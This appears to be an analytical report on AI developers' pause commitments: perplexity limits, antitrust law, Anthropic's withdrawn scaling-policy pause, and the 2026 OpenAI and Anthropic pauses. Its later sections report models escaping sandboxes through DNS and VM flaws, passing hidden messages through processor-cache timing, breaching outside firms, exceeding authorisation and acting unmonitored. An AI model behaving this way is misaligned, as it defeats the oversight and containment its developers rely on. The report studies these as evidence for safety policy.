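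A score also does not correspond to any particular danger. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, so nobody can say that 0.70 is the right place for a limit and 0.72 is too cautious. Perplexity also has an unknown floor above zero, because no model can predict text perfectly. Pachocki expects small improvements in the score to bring larger leaps in ability near this floor, so evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger jumps in ability between them.

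Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte text equally well, with negative logarithms adding up to 190. If one model divides the text into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.76, and if the other divides it into 200 longer ones, its log-perplexity is 0.95. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens gives both models the same score, 0.27 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested reporting scores this way. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, using the same method of dividing it into tokens, and reported 0.819. Suleyman called this access a special case. Other companies train on different mixtures of data, and a model trained on less code would do worse on OpenAI's code even if it were better at everything else.

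Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's scores, as InfoCom reported, because they come from the company's internal code. A joint limit would make this worse, because a developer approaching it would want high perplexity on the official text, whereas research teams have always tried to lower perplexity. The developer could leave most code out of pretraining, pass the test, and teach the model to program in a later stage that the test does not cover. An embedded evaluator with access to the training data might catch this, but the public would not.

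A limit would also affect developers unequally. OpenAI already has a model at about 0.76, so a limit of 0.70 would probably stop it before it stopped Microsoft, which could catch up during the wait. By proposing a limit that it would be among the first to reach, OpenAI would show that it is willing to accept a disadvantage, which its present proposal does not show. Even then, publishing the scores may make the leader less careful, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader takes less care as its lead shrinks, and everyone can see from the scores how close the race is. Pachocki acknowledges that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he thinks the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. His view is plausible if the scores lead to an agreement, but much less so if they don't.

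Anthropic had not published comparable scores by then. Thezvi suggests this was because of legal restrictions on what the company could say until 14 December, following its stock-market listing. The same newsletter reports that Anthropic told investors its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A rival estimating how likely Anthropic is to pause would have to take that statement seriously.

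### Competition law

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. A joint promise to slow down looks a lot like such an agreement. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat the promise as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A law on cooperative research offers only partial protection. Official guidelines on collaboration between competitors might have helped, but the government withdrew them in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

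Four subscribers to AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development and leaders of the other three publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. If they are right, the law forbids companies from agreeing to pause together, even though competition makes it harder for a company to keep a pause alone.

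Lawyers disagree about whether competition law allows AI developers to agree to slow their releases. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who says competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. He thinks the companies would have faced less legal risk if they had developed common safety protocols and let slower releases follow from them. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and are lawful. The European Commission fined carmakers that had worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. That precedent would count against developers who agreed to be no more careful than one another, but a joint promise to be more careful would be the opposite of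 what the carmakers agreed.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that Amodei and Altman can both have a point. Current and former officials think the law already permits cooperation on safety, and a 2014 policy statement supports sharing technical information about cyber threats. But that statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development, the capabilities of their models or the timing of releases, all of which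 a joint pause would cover. Mondaq also advises companies to limit exchanges of competitively sensitive information, but a shared perplexity limit would require such exchanges.

Legal risk also lowers the developers' payoff from pausing together. If doing so exposes each developer to an expected penalty of 1 unit, mutual pausing is worth 2 instead of 3, and it is stable only if h is above 2. A developer with an h of 3 would have to be 50% sure that its rival would pause, up from 33%. The Justice Department could therefore make pausing more likely, without requiring it, by stating clearly which joint commitments it would accept.

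Such a statement would not bring in developers outside American law. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily, a state newspaper, as saying that a global framework that excludes China "is not quite global". Amodei had written openly in his essay of widening America's lead. If the American companies made their pause depend on every serious competitor pausing too, a single Chinese developer that had no part in writing the terms could end the pause by continuing.

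## How a pause promise was withdrawn: Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic promised to pause in the first frontier safety framework and withdrew the promise a little over 29 months later, partly because it thought a company that pauses alone achieves little. The old versions of the policy are still public, so readers can trace the promise from one version to the next.

### The wording, version by version

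Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic warned that its higher safety levels might require research breakthroughs, and therefore committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build a model but not protect it. "Scaling" covered any broad gain in capability, including gains from better algorithms. Anthropic called its main duties at the next level, ASL-3, "difficult, binding constraints" and thought they might become relevant within a year or two.

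Anthropic also said it would measure a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI, so it could not use a rival's dangerous model as an excuse for its own.

When Anthropic announced the policy, it said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's call for such policies, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

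Version 2.0, from October 2024, specified how Anthropic would carry out the general promise. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that the company lacked, Anthropic would first try quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If these failed, it would take the model out of use or delete the weights. If another model in training became as capable, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" and established that this was sufficient. The condition for resuming was fairly clear, although Anthropic's own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would judge whether the company had met it.

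Other parts of the policy became looser. Under version 1.0, a model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help would have needed ASL-3 protections. In version 2.0, similar abilities led only to more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought they justified ASL-3. Anthropic also dropped a required sixfold margin between the models it tested and the threshold. The company had admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this margin and that its methods could not predict it with confidence.

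Version 2.1, in March 2025, removed a different promise shortly before it fell due. In 2023, Anthropic had undertaken to write its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. It now argued that dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. About seven weeks later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 with the ASL-4 measures still unwritten. (It had by then defined some of the abilities that would call for them.)

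Version 2.2, from May 2025, left the pause instructions unchanged. They covered what to do if ASL-3 security was missing, but Anthropic put that security in place the same month. For more dangerous models, Anthropic had only a general rule that it could deploy or store a model under ASL-3 if the model was well short of the next thresholds. A model beyond those thresholds would probably have needed ASL-4 protections. The policy therefore implied a pause for such a model, but Anthropic had not yet worked out what would end the pause.

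Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the obligation. Anthropic now recommends safeguards for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations that depend on competitors.

| Version | Pause language | What ends the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Meeting the safety level's requirements |
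| 2.0, October 2024 | "we will pause training" of models as capable as one that needs missing ASL-3 security | ASL-3 security that is in place and sufficient |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Same as 2.0 | Same as 2.0 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two situations involving rivals | A strong safety case or the loss of a significant lead in one situation, matching rivals' safety in the other |

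### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

Along with the pause promise, Anthropic removed its promises to withdraw a model or delete its weights, and its plan to define fixed lists of safeguards for future levels. It also dropped two smaller promises, to tell a US government body when a model needed more than basic protections and to run exercises for emergencies, including a pause in training.

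Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical weapons, and promised to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals do. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly annual outside review of whether the company had followed its own procedures.

The largest addition is a table that sets Anthropic's plans beside its recommendations for the industry. For a model that could help an expert team make a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers have protections strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, with security at roughly the second-highest of the five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. A gap between the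 protections required and those in place was a reason to stop under version 2.2, but is something to report under version 3.0.

Anthropic must now also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls public but not binding. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways past its filters that worked at least as well as the outsiders it pays to find them. In February, Anthropic was only moderately confident that it would succeed by January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met the goal in October 2026. So a company can meet a goal even without a penalty for missing it, though Anthropic judged its own success here, and meeting this goal did not require it to hold back a product.

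Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report that covers all its public models and explains why it thinks their benefits justify their risks. Anthropic must disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution is small relative to that of other companies' models. Outside experts must review the report only if it covers a model past the threshold for AI research and the public version leaves out important information. No model met that condition in February 2026. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

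### Revisions after February 2026

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July. In version 3.1, it said it could pause even where the policy did not require a pause. By version 3.4, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in such cases. This wording expresses a willingness to pause but leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

Version 3.3 lowered the level of harm required to cross the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which made it stricter, but raised the level of skill required, which made it looser. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could significantly help an expert-backed team build a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Under the new text, the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.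 Which change has the larger effect depends on whether models learn to assist specialists long before they can replace them.

Version 3.4, from 8 July 2026, narrowed one of the ways to meet the threshold for AI research. For example, if AI tools made research much faster but a chip shortage cancelled the gain and kept overall progress constant, Anthropic would not count this as the "dramatic acceleration" it has in mind. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The same version also reduced the group guaranteed to see an unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

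In November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he wanted AI development to slow down, but that stopping or pausing it was "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that the company would stop if it ever believed that AI could not be built safely.

### Anthropic's reasons

In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic says it had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the company would add safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also hoped that governments would be helping by the time the thresholds required protections that no single company could provide.

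Anthropic says this failed for three connected reasons. One is that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company could add safeguards as a precaution, but "we cannot rule it out" is a weak argument for restricting a whole industry.

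Meanwhile, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Some of the protections required at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that meeting SL5, RAND's highest security standard, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues against leaving the lead to less careful rivals.

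### Whether hard triggers distort safety work

Defenders of the revision can also argue that hard triggers distort safety work. If missing an item on a list would stop the company, its staff will work on that item even when something else would reduce the risk more. Examples at Anthropic include the three-month testing deadline, which led to rushed work, and the fixed lists of controls for future models, which the company found too rigid. Hard triggers also give the people who write the next list a reason to make it easy to meet. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was simple, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

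These examples support changing how a trigger works more than they support removing the pause. Anthropic solved the testing problem in 2024 by allowing more time, and it kept the pause. According to the same explanation, the company built better filters against biological weapons because the old policy required them. The worry about easy lists is more serious, but it applies to version 3.0 too. Under that version, Anthropic has to make a strong argument for safety in some cases, and it judges the argument's strength itself.

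### The dispute over a broken promise

Critics can point out that Anthropic called its ASL-3 duties binding and singled out the pause as notable. Williams and Freund noted in the GovAI commentary that many readers believed Anthropic. People may also have made career decisions partly because of such promises. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, although he does not name the pause as an example.

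The critics' other objection is the timing. Anthropic says that meeting ASL-3 was manageable, that higher levels might not be, and that it restructured the policy before reaching them. By this account, it withdrew the promise before keeping it became difficult, so the promise was never tested under the conditions that matter for credibility.

Anthropic can reply that it always said the policy would change, but its 2023 text only partly supports this. Version 1.0 did provide for "course corrections to existing levels and safety measures", and a policy that its board may amend is not a contract. But although Anthropic wrote that the contents of the higher levels would have to be developed over time, it hoped "the broad ASL framework can scale to extremely powerful AI". A reader could reasonably have concluded that the details would change while the link between missing safeguards and a pause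 would last.

Another reply is that sceptics lost nothing, but this defends only their judgment. It does not justify Anthropic's conduct or help those who had believed the company. Some people did doubt such promises from the start, as ITPro did in 2024 when sixteen companies made a similar promise in Seoul. Someone who had given the pause a 5% chance of surviving real pressure would have had little reason to rely on it.

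On the definitions used for other developers, Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment rather than breaking it. There is no public evidence that it kept training a model when the old rules required it to stop, and it had never made a hold commitment that would have forbidden the withdrawal. Williams and Freund also take a mixed view, preferring honesty to a promise the company would not keep but regretting the loss of scrutiny.

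The withdrawal also fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, which cover development as well as release. Anthropic said in version 2.2 that its policy helped satisfy those commitments, but version 3.0 contains no such statement.

### New evidence or new pressure

Some of Anthropic's three reasons for withdrawing the promise were newer than others. The ambiguity of the tests was partly a discovery made between 2023 and 2026, but version 2.2 of its policy had already allowed for long periods of doubt by requiring proof of safety. Anthropic was surprised that doubtful results persuaded so few people outside the company.

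In 2023 Anthropic wrote that safeguards for higher levels might need breakthroughs, and gave this as the reason for promising to pause. In 2026 the same difficulty became a reason for withdrawing the promise. The example of SL5 supports the withdrawal less than it seems to, because version 3.0 recommends only about SL4 where it names a RAND level. Whether one company could reach SL4 alone would matter more for the next pause.

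The remaining new information is that governments and rivals did not act, which concerns the consequences of pausing rather than how dangerous Anthropic's models are. Their inaction made the promise harder to keep and, in Anthropic's view, less useful to the world. Pressure therefore best explains the withdrawal, provided the word covers more than revenue. A company that cared only about safety might also refuse to pause alone if it thought careless rivals would take its place, though the same argument would suit a company that cared only about revenue.

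### What outsiders could tell

Anthropic deserves some credit for making the withdrawal easy for outsiders to see by announcing it and giving its reasons. An insincere company might have preferred to keep the word "pause" and define ASL-4 so loosely that the promise meant nothing, because that would have drawn less criticism.

Smaller changes were harder to follow. In early February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out one threshold for AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 dropped this threshold, and the company's explanation of the new version did not mention the removal. Anthropic had little to gain from avoiding the threshold, even though the omission looks suspicious. Crossing it would have required only ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and an argument about sabotage risks much like the reports it was already writing.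 Earlier changelogs described such changes one by one, but the entry for version 3.0 calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to the explanation.

Two private facts would best separate the two explanations: how close Anthropic's unreleased models were to the next thresholds in February 2026, and what its leaders thought they would lose by pausing. The company announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after the revision, so it may well have known when it revised the policy that a much stronger model was coming. It then chose not to release that model to the public, which counts against the idea that it rewrote the policy to sell the model. But neither the timing of the announcement nor the decision not to release the model shows why the leaders changed the policy.

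### What a better clause would have done

Version 2.2 already contained a competitor clause that Anthropic did not use. The clause would have let Anthropic lower its requirements in response to a dangerously careless rival if it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. If Anthropic had waited for such a rival, it would have had to justify the change by claiming that a particular event had occurred, and outsiders could have questioned that claim.

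This exit still did not cover safeguards that were impossible for a single company. A better clause could have allowed for them without giving up the whole promise. If an independent security expert confirmed that a company acting alone could not meet part of the ASL-4 standard, the clause could have let Anthropic replace that part with the strongest protection available and limit the model to internal work or a few trusted users. Anthropic would still have had to pause over any safeguard it could deliver but had not yet finished. Under the old policy, one impossible requirement could have stopped development indefinitely, which made it much easier to argue for dropping the pause.

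A notice period would have helped outsiders judge the motive. Version 3.0 took effect the day Anthropic published it. With six months' notice, the old rule would have applied until late August 2026. If no model was going to cross the next thresholds by then, waiting would have made little difference to the company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of companies revising a rule for long-term reasons would accept such a delay, but only 20% of those trying to exempt a particular model would. An observer who initially thought the two motives equally likely would be 80% sure of the long-term one after seeing a company accept the delay.

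None of this works if the board can delete the notice clause on the same day. The notice period would have to apply to changes to itself, and someone outside the company would need a way to enforce it. Anthropic moved slightly in the other direction with version 3.0, which lets it publish a new text on the day the changes take effect.

### Effects on trust

Much of what people say about the effect on trust is opinion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported in November that Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. That is evidence of a worse relationship, but by then the company had done many other things its critics might dislike, including listing its shares. No published survey compares trust in Anthropic before and after February 2026. Williams and Freund feared that version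 3.0 would lead other developers to weaken their own promises, but this has not been established.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into its choices in ways that are not obvious. The latest such choice is a six-week delay to the early training of its next model, reported on 30 November 2026 in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei presented the delay as a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger.

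## How a pause starts, runs and ends

Anthropic's six-week delay came at the end of a year in which it and OpenAI repeatedly stopped or postponed work on their most capable models. People call all of these decisions pauses, but they differ a great deal. OpenAI's pause in September interrupted work already under way, while Anthropic's delay postponed the start of a single training run. We can compare them by what started each pause, what it covered, how long it lasted, what condition had to be met before work resumed, and who judged whether it had been met.

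Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well when a model attempts tasks. Some also affected inference, which means running a model to produce output.

| Pause | What started it | What it covered | Length | Resumption condition | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research clusters, July | Break-in at Hugging Face | Inference that could execute code or reach the internet | Varied by job | Each job safe under new controls | OpenAI |
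| Astra, from 7 August | Critical level not ruled out | Internal Astra work below the new security standard | Varied by job | Job moved to a secure environment | OpenAI |
| Reinforcement learning, summer | Hugging Face and Astra | Latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger defences and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| Largest training run, to 28 August | Hugging Face and Astra | One large reinforcement learning run | No date set | Working safeguards, more evidence of alignment | OpenAI |
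| Tool-using work, September | Model in training reached the internet | Most capable models, wherever they used tools | No date set; 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal safety tests | Public release planned for October | No date reported | None reported | OpenAI |
| Tests and training environments, July and August | Trouble during cyber evaluations | External cyber evaluations, riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | None reported | Anthropic |
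| Pretraining, November | No incident; a higher standard | Next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment | Anthropic |
| General release, November | Safety work at risk of falling behind | New frontier models | No date reported | Safeguards that keep pace with development | Anthropic |
| Waiting period, announced in November | Completion of a new frontier model | Using it to improve later models | 14 days | None beyond the wait | No judgment needed |

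### OpenAI's summer halts

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely resume. Some jobs restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes first.

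The Astra pause of 7 August worked similarly. By 18 August, some Astra jobs met the new security standard, but OpenAI still had a significant number on hold. It was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. This order was sensible because much of the evidence needed to end a pause comes from running the model, and a company that stops all work may be unable to gather it.

Resuming one job at a time wastes less research, but it is hard for outsiders to follow because the pause has no clear end. A company could restart the jobs it cares about most and still truthfully say that the pause continues.

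OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, run its own attacks on them and extend its monitoring. It disclosed the halt on 18 August but did not say when it began or ended. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued.

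The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was using smaller runs to study how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. It restarted the large run ten days later. On 1 September, OpenAI said it had restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and that it had set higher bars for the run's training environment. But a model in a secure environment isn't necessarily well behaved. OpenAI may have had good evidence that the environment was secure and the model well behaved, since it published encouraging tests of Astra's behaviour in the same announcement. But it had never said how much evidence of alignment would be enough, so outsiders could not tell whether the run had met that part of the condition.

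### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the run. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, it then said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and inference that involved tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer, so the cause is unclear from the news coverage.

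OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. To test them, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape from virtual machines, the simulated computers that separate them from the real one. They also found that isolated agents could send each other messages by changing the contents of a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. It announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

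An exercise like this is useful evidence, but a list of repaired flaws does not show how many remain. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by comparing two catches, and the same method can estimate the number of flaws. Suppose one red team finds 20 flaws and a second team, working separately, finds 15, with 10 flaws on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. A company could promise to resume only when the estimated number of remaining flaws falls below a stated limit. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to overlook the same flaws, which is a serious risk when both consist of copies of the company's own models.

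Part of the September pause is still in force. OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access, using stored copies of web pages, and plans to continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget noted that OpenAI did not explain what those safeguards would be.

The repairs were also in some doubt. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

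During the pause, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Of all these decisions, this one is closest to what most people would expect from a pause commitment, because OpenAI held back a product with a planned release date after a bad test result. But OpenAI's main thresholds concern what a model can do, and this result concerned what it tended to do, so the company seems to have used its judgment rather than applied a threshold.

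### Anthropic's delays

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the settings in which models practise tasks). Like OpenAI in July, Anthropic stopped the kind of work in which agents could cause harm outside the company.

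The November delay followed no such incident. Amodei attributed it to a "higher standard of safety" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic is using the time to improve the security of its model weights and its alignment work. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

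On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News reported that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. This could mean releasing the next model as soon as its safeguards are ready, or waiting much longer. Because the pause applies to "general" release, Anthropic could still give a model to selected partners, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview.

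The third announcement was a standing rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research on future models. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention. Amodei proposes a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days for the same purpose.

A simple example suggests how much this difference could matter. Suppose a new model has a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to sabotage research, and testers have the same chance of finding it each day, taking 30 days on average. Suppose also that each generation of models takes 120 days to develop, plus the wait.

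| Wait | Chance of finding the flaw before the wait ends | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 37% | 2.7 |
| 60 days | 86% | 2.0 |
| 90 days | 95% | 1.7 |

The figures are invented. The real slowdown would be smaller because staff and older models can keep doing research during the wait. The wait achieves little unless the company tests the model during it. If flaws take weeks to find, 14 days will often be too short. Amodei's longer figure for the law suggests he sees value in a longer wait but may be reluctant to impose one on Anthropic while its rivals have none.

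The 14-day rule has a clear advantage over a capability threshold because it applies whenever the company finishes training a frontier model, so nobody has to interpret a test result first. People could still argue about what counts as a new model. A company that improves its models continuously might describe each version as an update to the last one and never start the 14 days.

### Which pauses followed a written trigger

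The pauses connected with Astra had the clearest basis in a written trigger of any. Forlini describes the Preparedness Framework's rule for Critical models as a commitment to pause development. Strictly, the rule requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards, and a pause follows only if they are missing. OpenAI acted before it established that Astra was Critical, which was stricter than a narrow reading of the text. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. But after the pause had begun, OpenAI still had to decide which work to stop and what would be enough to restart it.

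The cause of the two-week halt in reinforcement learning is less clear. In August, OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, and told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September, it said the halt came after the Hugging Face incident. The same day, Fortune (2026) quoted an explanation that Astra's release was late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face".

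How far observers should trust the framework depends on why OpenAI stopped training. If the evidence about Astra was enough on its own, the framework can restrain OpenAI even when nobody outside the company has noticed a problem. If OpenAI stopped because its agents had broken into another company, observers have learned only that it will pause after a public embarrassment, which the next model to cross a threshold may not cause.

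The companies decided on the other interruptions case by case. OpenAI had no published trigger for a DNS mistake, and Amodei calls Anthropic's November measures voluntary. Discretion was useful, because a framework written in advance would probably have missed some of these problems. But discretion also allows a company to carry on, and the public record of 2026 covers the times companies stopped in far more detail than the times they considered stopping and didn't.

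Amodei's promise to stop if AI cannot be built safely has no trigger that anyone could check, because it depends entirely on Anthropic's leaders changing their minds. As thezvi objects, Amodei does not explain why he thinks the company would discover the danger and then act on it.

OpenAI's monitoring rules from August contain a much more definite trigger, though it applies to individual jobs. The system monitors models that use tools and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

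OpenAI later built a "Control Room" that can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. The control is built into the systems that run the models, so each research team does not need its own way to shut down a job. Most of the delay now comes from detecting a problem and deciding what to do. The alert and decision can take up to an hour, and 35 seconds adds about 1% to that hour.

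### Reviews between stages

On 18 November, OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* its safety reviews between research, internal use and public release. These reviews could make some pauses unnecessary. During research, the model runs in isolated environments without live internet access. During internal use, staff can connect it to the internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal systems, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. For public release, OpenAI also needs protections against misuse by many people.

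When a company reviews a model between stages, the model stays at its current stage until someone approves the next one. If the company's leaders disagree about the evidence, they will therefore tend to hold the model back. Without a review they would tend to carry on, because someone would have to stop work already under way, usually against the wishes of the people doing it.

Reviews between stages have two weaknesses. If a review delays a release that the company had not announced, outsiders won't know about the delay, so the company's caution earns it no credibility. Reviews also don't stop a model from becoming more dangerous within a stage. For example, a long training run can make a model much more capable while it is still in research.

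OpenAI published guidelines on 28 September, three days before it resumed training. They address the second weakness because they call for a safety argument before a training run continues. Ideally the argument would be as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI describes that as an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to predict.

A company can also move a model back a stage. IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site, describes how OpenAI restored limited internal use of a model after an earlier pause. The behaviour OpenAI had seen included a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop if it had not timed out first. OpenAI deliberately made its new controls strict at first and adjusted them later. It saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the first several weeks. Starting with strict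 controls and loosening them gradually lets a company gather evidence from real use, which it cannot do while the model is switched off, and limits the damage if it resumed too soon.

### A date, a condition, or both

A pause can end on a set date, when a condition is met, or by a combination of the two. Suppose a company stops training to improve its security, and the work is equally likely to take 4, 8 or 16 weeks. The company can set an end date six weeks away or promise to wait until the work is done. It can also use both, and resume at whichever comes first or whichever comes last.

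The choice depends on who judges whether the work is finished. Under pressure to resume, a lenient judge declares it finished after two weeks whether or not it is, instead of waiting until it is finished as an honest judge would.

| When the pause ends | Average length, honest judge | Work finished, honest judge | Length, lenient judge | Work finished, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | 6 weeks | One time in three | 6 weeks | One time in three |
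| Condition only | 9.3 weeks | Always | 2 weeks | Never |
| Later of the two | 10 weeks | Always | 6 weeks | One time in three |
| Earlier of the two | 5.3 weeks | One time in three | 2 weeks | Never |

A pause that ends as soon as a condition is met works very well if the judge is honest but very badly if the judge is lenient. Adding a minimum length makes the honest company wait only 0.7 weeks longer on average, and it stops the lenient one from resuming after two weeks. Requiring both is therefore the best choice for a company that wants people to believe it, unless the extra wait is very expensive. Ending the pause when either requirement is met would appeal to a company afraid of getting stuck, but it allows training to resume with the work unfinished.

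Anthropic's pretraining delay is the better structured of the two companies' main pauses. It lasts at least six weeks, and longer if progress is unsatisfactory. However, "satisfactory" has no published definition, so only the six-week minimum constrains the company. OpenAI relied on conditions with no minimum pause length for its largest run and its September pause, and judged for itself whether they were met. It may well have judged honestly, but an observer in the example who sees a pause end early cannot tell whether the work went quickly or the judge was lenient.

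On the first day of the September incident, nobody knew how long the repairs would take. If a company must commit to pausing for at least six weeks whenever it finds a leak, it may become reluctant to admit that it has found one. A short minimum would reduce this problem. A company could also set a date for publishing a progress report instead of a date for resuming, so that the public doesn't lose track of a long pause.

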